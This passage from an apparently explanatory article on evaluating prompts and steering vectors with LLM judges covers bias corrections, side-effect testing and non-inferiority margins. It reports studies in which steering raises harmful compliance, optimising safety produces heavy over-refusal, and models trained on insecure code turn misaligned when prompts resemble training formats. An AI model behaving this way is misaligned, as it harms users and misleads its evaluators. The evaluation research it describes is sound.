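The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the labelled and unlabelled pairs. If the judge had picked the changed answer on 66% of the labelled pairs but 60% of the unlabelled ones, the labelled pairs would probably have been unusually favourable to the changed answers, and the estimate should come down a little. When both sets come from the same source, the term is zero on average, so even a badly biased judge adds no bias to the estimate.

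The weight *λ* sets how far to trust the adjustment. At 0 the judge has no influence, and at 1 its averages count in full. The value that gives the smallest variance is

*λ* = covariance of human and judge labels / [(1 + *m*/*n*) × variance of judge labels]

where *m* is the number of labelled pairs. The covariance is *Jθ*(1 − *θ*) = 0.1 and the variance of the judge's labels is 0.24, so *λ* is 0.1 / (1.4 × 0.24), or about 0.3. In the example, the judge happens to pick the changed answer on exactly 60% of both sets, so the estimate stays at 50%.

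| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 60% | ±4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±19 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6.5 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error and is the only one of the four to miss the value implied by people's verdicts. That margin accounts only for sampling error.

### What a verdict is worth in human labels

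PPI++ reduced the margin by only half a point, despite 500 extra verdicts. Dorner and colleagues explain why by calculating how many human labels a judge can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's, then

largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ*² = *J*² × *θ*(1 − *θ*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

They prove that no unbiased method can do better when both sets of labels are yes-or-no and the labelled items are a random sample. For the team, *ρ*² is 0.16 × 0.25 / 0.24, or about 0.17, and the factor is 1.2. With unlimited verdicts from this judge, 200 human labels would be as informative as 240, so the verdicts can replace at most 40 labels. With 500 verdicts, the 200 labels are as informative as 227, so 18 or 19 verdicts replace one human label.

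The reduction in human labels grows slowly until the judge is very accurate. The table assumes that people have no overall preference and that the judge errs equally in both directions.

| Judge's agreement with people | Youden's J | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 238 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 392 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1,053 |

The subtitle of the paper by Dorner and colleagues, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", refers to the case where the score is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and the judge is right about those answers no more often than the model is right about the questions. In that case *ρ*² is at most one half, so adding the judge is at best as useful as doubling the number of labels. For example, suppose a model gets 90 answers in 100 right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If the judge catches all 10 wrong answers,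 its mistakes are 10 right answers that it rejects, so half of its rejections are false. Then *ρ*² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the judge misses some of the wrong answers, the factor is lower.

That limit does not strictly apply to the invented team, whose judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs while the win rate is 50%. The general formula does apply, and it allows a smaller factor. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench gave a factor below two for all six models. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, yes-or-no verdicts gave a factor above two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7b. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor, which then slightly exceeded two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

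Those judges are old, but the theorem depends on how good the judge is relative to the model under test, and both keep improving. A task avoids this limit if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when the answer must contain a required citation. Judging whether an answer criticizes the user fairly is probably not much easier than writing fair criticism.

Rogan–Gladen needs a more accurate judge. The variance formula implies that, when people have no preference and the judge errs equally both ways, the correction beats human labels alone only if *J* is above 0.71 (about 85% agreement) and the number of verdicts is very large. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on human-labelled Chatbot Arena pairs and found none accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

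### The case for labelling once

A team that has labelled its own comparison therefore has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen. The formula is appealing because a team might label one calibration set and reuse it for every later intervention. Lee and colleagues defend this practice on the grounds that calibration sets are expensive and tend to stay fixed, while the share of good answers changes with each new batch. Rogan–Gladen allows for that change because it uses the judge's error rates measured separately on the pairs people decided each way, so the proportions of the two groups don't matter.

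Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI++ can give the wrong answer when the labelled pairs come from a prompt with a different true win rate, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Suppose the labelled pairs came from an earlier prompt whose answers people preferred 70% of the time, and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6 on both prompts. The judge would have picked the earlier prompt's answers on 68% of pairs. The new prompt's raw score is 60%, which Rogan–Gladen still corrects to the true 50%. The prediction-powered estimate with *λ* = 1 is 70 + (60 − 68) = 62%, and a smaller *λ* moves it closer to the old prompt's 70%.

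All this assumes that the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on which answer people prefer, so its error rates are the same in the old comparison and the new one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could make this assumption false, and suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long answers.

Their experiments don't test the assumption. They held the judge's error rates constant in the simulation where Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased and its rivals did not. In their test on Chatbot Arena data, the correction reduced the bias in all six models' win rates, but they drew each model's labelled pairs at random from the same comparisons they then scored. The result is good evidence for calibrating on one's own comparison, but it gives little support for borrowing a calibration from another.

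### A correction that enlarged the error

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when two models share one calibration set and the judge's error rates differ between them. When both models' scores go through the same correction, the specificity cancels out of the difference, leaving

corrected difference = (*p*_A − *p*_B) / *J*

Since *J* is positive for any judge better than chance, this correction cannot change which model is ahead. If the raw scores put the models in the wrong order, the corrected scores will too, by a larger margin. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with a shared calibration set, once adjusted to be unbiased, is the same formula as Rogan–Gladen.

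The study first simulated pairs of models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one series, *J* varied while the gap between the judge's *J* on the two models (Δ*J*) stayed at 0.05. Even this small gap made the 95% intervals from shared calibration miss the true difference too often at moderate values of *J*, and the problem grew as *J* fell. In another series, *J* was 0.3 for one model and Δ*J* rose from zero. When Δ*J* reached 0.3, shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. The intervals from PPI++ with labels from each model contained the true difference close to 95% of the time throughout.

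Fiedler then used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels for Qwen only, as a team might if it had already labelled its current model's answers and wanted to try a new model.

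Gemma's true lead over Qwen on the 717 biology questions was 4.8 percentage points. The table gives estimates of this lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Labels used | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
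| Rogan–Gladen, separate | Both models, twice as many | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | Both models, same total | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++ | Both models, twice as many | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

Mistral Large accepted the reasoning behind 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. This was enough to put Qwen ahead in the raw scores, 82.6% to 69.9%. The judge's *J* on Qwen's answers was 0.38, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives −33 points. The interval around this corrected gap is far from zero, so a reader who saw only that result would conclude that Gemma, the better model, was much worse.

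Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because *J* on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the lead, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. The most likely reason is an unlucky split. With *J* so low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, and Gemma seems to have done about 4 points better on those than on the rest.

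Biology was the worst of the four subjects, but the intervals for Δ*J* excluded zero with both judges, which was a clear warning. Mathematics is more worrying because the intervals for Δ*J* included zero, so there was no such warning. The two models were practically tied in mathematics and *J* was moderate, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large as judge put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0). In law, Mistral Large's raw scores gave almost exactly the true gap, but only because it had overrated both models by similar amounts.

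These are small models, and the judges had an awkward task, so the size of the errors may not carry over to other evaluations. The mechanism will. Fiedler derives the error that borrowed rates cause in a single score:

error = [*θ* × (true *q*₁ − borrowed *q*₁) − (1 − *θ*) × (true *q*₀ − borrowed *q*₀)] / borrowed *J*

For the invented team, this is [0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × (−0.15)] / 0.5 = 0.2, the 20-point error from using the borrowed rates. Three-quarters of that error comes from the specificity term, which reflects how often the judge picks the changed answer when people prefer the old one.

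### Why the changed answers need their own labels

A system prompt or a steering vector often changes features that affect a judge's score, such as length, formatting, apologies and phrases of doubt. The judge may therefore make different mistakes on answers produced with and without the intervention, even though both sets come from the same model.

Suppose the team has its judge mark each answer as candid or not, and people would call 40% of the answers candid both with and without the new prompt. On the baseline answers, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so it marks 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% as candid. The new prompt makes the model add "I may be wrong" to its answers, which leads the judge to mark more of the uncandid ones as candid. Its specificity drops to 0.6, and it marks 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% as candid. The score rises by 12 points even though the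 model is no more candid. If the team corrects both scores with the error rates from the baseline answers, the false gain grows to 12 / 0.7, or about 17 points.

Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the signed errors in the two groups, not on the judge's overall accuracy. In the example, the judge overstates candour by 8 points in the baseline answers and by 20 in the changed ones, which produces a false gain of 12 points.

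The evidence is mixed on whether changing a prompt breaks a judge's calibration. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a judge on one system's answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, then checked the calibration on other systems answering the same prompts. It held for a near copy of the system, a stronger model and, most relevant here, a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose answers the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the reference labels came from GPT-5, and a judge may share some reactions to style with GPT-5 that it doesn't share with people. Success with one changed prompt is also weak evidence that the calibration would hold for a prompt meant to change the model's tone.

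Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing the calibration for each new system. The evaluator labels a small random sample of the system's answers, subtracts the calibrated judge's prediction from each label, and tests whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, the old calibration no longer holds. They also found that adding answer length to the calibration improved the ranking of systems.

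A small audit catches only large failures. With 50 yes-or-no labels and a judge like the invented team's, the audit would measure the average difference to within about 13 points. It would detect a 31-point shift but could easily miss the 10-point shift that worries the team. Narrowing the margin to 6 points takes about 200 labels, and with that many the team can estimate the win rate directly, without the old calibration.

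### Limiting the judge's error rates

An evaluator can require only that the judge's error rates fall within a plausible range, a middle course between trusting old rates and estimating new ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, using constrained maximum likelihood. The method restricts sensitivity and specificity to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled items, and finds the values of these rates and the true score that together best fit both the human labels and the judge's verdicts. For the invented team, sensitivity would have to lie between about 75% and 84%, and specificity between about 54% and 65%.

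The limits matter when the labelled and unlabelled items disagree, because without them the search might fit a surprising raw score by using an implausibly bad judge. In the team's case the two sets agree exactly, so the limits have no effect and the estimate is again 50%.

This method isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, but it has a smaller variance. On synthetic and real data, Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% below that of the alternatives, roughly the effect of 10% more labels. When they split the items by how confident the judge was and fitted each group separately, the reduction reached about 30% at best, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest.

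The intervals for the changed answers still have to be calculated from labels on those answers. In the candour example, if the team used the baseline answers instead, the interval for the judge's specificity would lie around 0.8 and, with enough labels, exclude the true value of 0.6 for the changed answers. The method would then attribute most of the extra 12 points to real candour.

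## Did safety or ability get worse elsewhere?

Even a perfectly corrected win rate covers only the comparison the judge and raters made. The candour prompt could make the invented team's assistant more candid but also worse at arithmetic or quicker to refuse harmless requests, and 500 comparisons of everyday answers might not show either problem. Evaluators look for such losses by giving both the baseline and the changed model tests unrelated to the intervention's purpose.

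### What to measure

Measuring safety requires at least two metrics. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neither is very informative alone, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second.

Yang and colleagues used most of the tests in the table below in SteerScope, the set of measures they published in October 2026 with *Does Steering Break Your Model?*

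| Property | Example of a test | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | JailbreakBench, harmful requests | A judge |
| False refusals | JailbreakBench, harmless requests | A judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, a true statement against a common misconception | Answer key |
| Social bias | BBQ, questions that invite a stereotyped answer | Answer key |
| Knowledge | MMLU | Answer key |
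| Mathematics | MATH | Answer key |
| Exact instruction following | IFEval | Fixed rules |
| Fluency and relevance | Everyday instructions | A judge |
| Later turns | MT-Bench follow-up questions | A judge |
| Other languages | Translated everyday instructions | A judge |

Answer keys and fixed rules are preferable where they exist, because a warmer tone or an extra paragraph can't make a wrong option right. But they can still miss problems. Yang and colleagues scored the multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, so a vector that garbles long answers could leave those scores unchanged. An evaluator should therefore include some tests in which the model writes out its answer.

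Harmful compliance has no answer key, so judges score it, and an apology in the answer can sway them. It helps to have people read a sample of the answers, including some the judge rated safe.

Most test sets contain single questions in English, so evaluators can easily forget to test later conversation turns and other languages. A one-turn test would have missed URIAL's weakness on follow-up questions.

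### Higher judged scores with less knowledge

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, checked whether judged scores track ability. They combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, in which every question has a correct answer. They then trained three versions of Llama-3-8B, each already trained on a different set of example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows each model's scores before and after this second round. The judged score is the win rate against a version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard.

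| First training set | Judged score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judged score rose and knowledge fell every time. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and safety improved substantially only in the Magpie model.

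Feuer and colleagues also altered the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The tone change was larger, since it affected the whole answer rather than one fact, but a developer who wants an honest assistant would probably still not choose those penalties.

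The paper's comparison of public rankings doesn't fully support its broader claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with these abilities. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 with one collection of fixed-answer tests and 0.51 with another, while the two collections correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, the true correlation behind the 0.40 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

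These were trained models, but Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) later found a similar split between judged behaviour and ability when the weights stay fixed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, they tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's internal features. They gave two Llama models 171 MMLU questions and asked for written reasoning before each answer. They repeated this for 14 styles, asking for the style in the prompt, steering towards it, or doing both. GPT-4o-mini scored style and coherence out of 5, and the researchers measured accuracy against an answer key.

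| Model and method | Requested style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unchanged | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unchanged | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

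Steering beat the prompt on both models when judged on style alone, but it made accuracy about 20 percentage points lower than the prompt did on the smaller model and about 13 points lower on the larger one. When steered towards an "educational" style, the 8B model answered 24.7% of questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of these errors were answers that Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong because they weren't in the required format.

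The prompt showed no harm to safety or ability, but that is less impressive on the 70B model, where it raised the style score by only 0.02 points, because an intervention that does almost nothing will rarely do harm. A fairer comparison would measure how much each method harms safety and ability when the methods have the same effect on the target.

### Twenty-three methods on fifteen measures

SteerScope makes that comparison possible. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B express one of 500 concepts in their answers. Eight calculate a steering vector or a similar intervention directly from activations or existing features, nine train the intervention, and two use a separate network to produce it from a description. The other four are two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. Most steering methods ran at 14 strengths.

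One of the 15 measures is how clearly the answers express the concept, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 2. Eleven more are side effects, covering the table's first eight rows and general language understanding. (Fluency and relevance count separately, as do two forms of bias.) The last three are how much of the effect survives in other languages, how it depends on the number of training examples, and how much it varies with the choice of examples. Yang and colleagues average the eleven side effects as

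average side effect = (1/11) × sum of (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the measure

and reverse the sign for measures on which a lower score is better. An average of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by a tenth of their range.

On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the better of the two prompts also had a larger average side effect. Some steering methods had beaten that prompt on AxBench's measures, but those cover only the concept, relevance and fluency.

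A different weighting of the eleven measures could have changed the result, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. When every weighting was equally likely, the prompt kept its position in more than 99.8% of them on each model. When they favoured weightings that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

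Prompting wasn't better in every way. Steering could reach stronger effects than the prompt did, though with worse side effects, and its strength is adjustable. Weak steering improved some scores. On Gemma-2-2B, some MMLU gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector, so those gains came from the vector's direction and not just from a small disturbance. The study tested adding a topic to answers on two fairly old models, and the balance between prompting and steering could be different for a property like candour.

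Judges score four of the eleven side effects: relevance, fluency, harmful compliance and false refusals. The evidence for the judge of concept expression, relevance and fluency comes from AxBench, where five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge was about as good as one more rater, but the raters agreed only moderately.

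The side effects of steering differed in other languages. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method in English, then used it on the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows five of the 13 methods they report for the smaller model. Scores run from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score in the same language.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
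|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Vectors made by subtracting average activations had the same effect on the target in English as they had on average in the other languages, but they did more than twice as much damage outside English. Of the 13 methods, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and nine reduced fluency more, though a few of these differences were tiny. A developer who checked only the target would conclude that most of these interventions worked equally well everywhere. The target, relevance and fluency scores all come from the same judge, and the people who validated it had not rated answers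 to these translated prompts.

### What steering does to safety

Steering a model towards a trait that has no obvious connection with safety can change how it responds to harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait and the model. The largest changes occurred when the requests included text meant to weaken refusals. Without it, the change was usually below 15 points.

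A trait's name was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected harmful compliance. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised compliance, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems lowered it. A better predictor was how far the steering vector pointed along or against the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. In one test condition, this overlap explained at least 85% of the differences in effect between vectors in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

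The same overlap affected harmless requests. A vector that worked against refusal made the model refuse fewer of them, and one that reinforced refusal made it refuse many more. An evaluator who measured only compliance with harmful requests would have counted the second vector as a safety improvement.

Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction undid only about 15% to 25% of the change in harmful compliance in the five larger models. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) undid much more by training a correction for each vector. Their method searches for the one direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests while keeping the steering effect and avoiding new false refusals. The table gives the average rate of harmful compliance over three steered traits and seven test conditions.

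| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steered, refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steered, trained correction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The trained correction removed all of the harmful compliance that steering had added in the two Qwen models, and about 93% of it in Llama. According to a judge, the corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original steering effect on average, although this fell to about 75% for Qwen2.5-14B when steering towards a trait.

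False refusals barely changed on ordinary instructions. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the corrected vector caused up to 4.2 points more false refusals than the uncorrected one, and at worst 3.2 points more than the unsteered model. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals in one Llama experiment, harmful compliance fell a little further, but false refusals rose to 13 points above the unsteered rate. Without either limit, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model lost the trait it was supposed to show. Optimising a single safety score can therefore produce a model that refuses far too much.

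Harmful requests are only one part of safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used five steering methods to change refusal, hallucination or bias in three main models, then measured the effects on other properties across 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects as

side effect = √(mean of squared changes in the other scores)

so an improvement counts as a side effect too. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, along with moral and political judgments. The average change in these areas exceeded 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5 points in the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions in unpredictable directions, from 25% to the right in one case to 28% to the left in another.

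GPT-4o scored the social behaviours, so some of those changes could reflect its bias as a judge. That bias can't explain all the changes, because scores also changed a lot on the moral and political questions, which have fixed answer options.

The stable reasoning scores seem to conflict with the 20-point loss of accuracy under Auto Steer. One likely reason for the difference is that Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts beyond a fixed limit. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Their main reasoning tests were also multiple choice, while Sprejer and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, which gave the steering more text to disrupt.

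Conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for, usually had smaller side effects than unfiltered steering for the same benefit, but it did not remove them. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered conditionally to stop contradicting a supplied text, it still carried out more harmful requests, agreed with more toxic statements about demographic groups and did worse on moral questions. For bias, the condition often failed because the relevant prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

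### Problems that standard tests miss

A model can pass all of these tests and still behave badly in situations they don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained into a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without saying so. Such training can also make a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They tested three fixes: mixing good examples into the training data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected.

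All three largely passed the standard questions, but the problem returned when a prompt resembled the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but required answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 22.3%.

Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards worked much better, but the model still failed 0.41% of the time with the coding format, about ten times the rate without it. An evaluator could easily miss this, because they would need about 730 answers in that format for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

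Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as malicious. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. In a related experiment, training the model on answers it had written itself reduced the problem, but 11.6% of its answers were still misaligned when it was given the exact inoculation prompt.

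The experiments were small and artificial, and they did not test a system prompt or steering vector as the fix. But they show that the effect of a prompt much like the invented team's can depend on the model's earlier training, which the team probably can't inspect. So the team should run its safety tests with the candour prompt in place, and repeat some of them in the formats its users need, such as code, templates and role-play.

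### How small a loss is acceptable

An evaluator who runs ten extra tests will almost always find that something got slightly worse, and needs a rule for deciding whether it matters. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set the rule in advance. It fixed each method's steering strength on one set of data and the pass marks on another, and used neither set for the final test. To pass, a method had to control the target behaviour, preserve general ability and keep working when the prompt changed.

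None of the eight combinations of model and method in the main comparison passed all three tests. Four preserved ability and one was robust, but all eight failed on control. One of the failures was steering on Gemma-7B, which raised target accuracy from 32% to 74%. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the pass marks, so an evaluator has to justify them as well as set them early.

A non-inferiority test can show that any loss of safety or ability is acceptably small. The evaluator chooses a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable loss. The intervention passes only if the 95% interval for the change excludes losses that large or larger. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a small experiment can miss even a large loss.

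When both versions answer the same *n* questions, only the questions whose outcome changes affect the result:

change = (newly right − newly wrong) / *n*

standard error = √[((newly right + newly wrong)/*n* − change²) / *n*]

Suppose the invented team gives its assistant 500 knowledge questions with and without the candour prompt, and will accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points in accuracy. The prompt changes 25 answers from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, so the net change is zero. The standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.8 points. The prompt doesn't pass, because a loss of more than 2 points is still possible. If the team used 2,000 questions and 10% of answers again changed, evenly split between the two directions, the interval would be ±1.4 points and the prompt would pass.

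Testing both versions on the same questions narrows the interval. If each had answered a different 2,000 questions and got 80% right, the interval would be ±2.5 points, too wide for this margin. The team should also run the unchanged assistant twice to see how many outcomes change through sampling alone. If many do, averaging several answers to each question would narrow the interval further.

To have an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero, the team needs

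*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960

questions. If the prompt really costs 1 point, it needs about 7,840, because the true loss is then only 1 point away from the margin.

A statistically significant loss can still fall within the allowed margin. In the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, the second round of training lowered the UltraChat model's knowledge score by 1.8 points, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.5. This clear decline would pass a 3-point margin but fail a 2-point one, because the interval extends past 2 points. An evaluator who set the margin after seeing the result could therefore decide whether the model passed.

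The margin for an acceptable decline should also depend on the harm the decline would cause. Two more harmful answers per hundred harmful requests may be too many, even if a two-point drop in trivia accuracy would be acceptable in exchange for more candour. Checking a small margin on a rare failure requires a large sample. If a model carries out none of 100 harmful requests, its true rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of carrying out none of them ((1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

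Each measure needs its own margin. In an average of eleven measures, a 22-point drop in one lowers the average by only 2 points if the others stay the same. Requiring a pass on every measure keeps the average from hiding such a drop, but it makes a harmless intervention more likely to fail by chance. With five unrelated measures and an 80% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all five is 33%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,400 questions per measure instead of 1,960.

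## How are the tests combined into a verdict?

The invented team now has results from every kind of test, and they conflict. Three judges prefer the candour prompt's answers, but a sham prompt does almost as well and people show no preference. Each test addresses a different explanation for the gain, so the verdict depends on which explanations remain possible. Counting the favourable results isn't enough, because three judges that all prefer long answers would make the same mistake.

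### Seven steps in order of cost

Running the cheapest tests first lets an evaluator drop a weak intervention early. To know when to stop, the evaluator needs to choose the smallest gain worth having, which the invented team might set at a win rate of 55%. Each 95% interval then leads to one of three decisions:

- If the whole interval is below 55%, the team stops, because any gain is too small to matter.
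- If the interval reaches 55% or more and lies entirely above 50%, the gain has survived, and the team goes on to the next test.
- If the interval includes both 50% and 55%, the test was too small to decide. The team adds prompts or goes on to the next test.

The steps, with costs for a test on 500 prompts, are:

1. Write down the claim, the smallest gain worth having, the largest acceptable losses and the point at which testing will end. This needs no judge calls or human labels. Stop if no available measure could show the claim to be false.
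2. Re-analyse the existing verdicts for length and order. The length regression is free, and judging every pair again in the opposite order takes 500 verdicts. Stop if the gain depends on the order of the answers. Stop also if it is too small at equal length and the extra words were not part of the intended benefit.
3. Give the same answers to a judge from another model family. This takes 500 verdicts, plus about 40 control pairs that people have labelled. Stop if the new judge passes the control but finds too small a gain.
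4. Compare the changed answers directly with answers from a sham, and then with answers from the simplest alternative. Each comparison takes 500 new answers and 500 verdicts. Stop if the intervention's lead is too small.
5. Score fresh prompts with a held-out judge. This takes 500 to 2,000 prompts, with two answers and one verdict for each. Stop if the gain is too small. A team that wrote a single draft, tested it once and never used the judge to design it can skip this step.
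6. Collect human labels, from experts if ordinary readers would miss the mistakes. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 pairs, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 780. Stop if people's preference is too small, or if the budget runs out before the interval rises above 50%.
7. Run the safety and ability checks. A margin of two percentage points takes about 2,000 questions per measure, and both versions of the model have to answer them. Reject the intervention if a loss exceeds its margin, and don't count an undecided result as a pass.

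Judge calls are cheap. Norman and colleagues report that their 21 judges cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. The invented team's prompt, rubric and two answers total roughly 1,200 tokens, so 500 verdicts cost between 9 cents and $3, plus a little for the judge's short reply. A judge that reasons at length before answering costs more. People are much more expensive, since reading 200 pairs at three minutes each takes ten hours.

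Ability tests with answer keys could come before the human labels by that arithmetic, but they come last because there is little point in measuring the side effects of an intervention that has no benefit. A team that expects side effects, for example from strong steering, should run these tests earlier.

The team also has to fix the sample size in advance. If it tests for significance after every 100 verdicts, up to 500, and stops at the first significant result, its chance of finding a difference when none exists rises from 5% to about 14%.

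Testing many measures creates a similar problem if the team plans to announce success when any one of them improves. In their July audit of judge replacement, Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons and applied the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on. A team that requires the gain to pass every step doesn't need this correction, because each added requirement makes a false success less likely.

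### The invented team's verdict

| Test | Win rate against the baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, raw | 60% | 56% to 64% |
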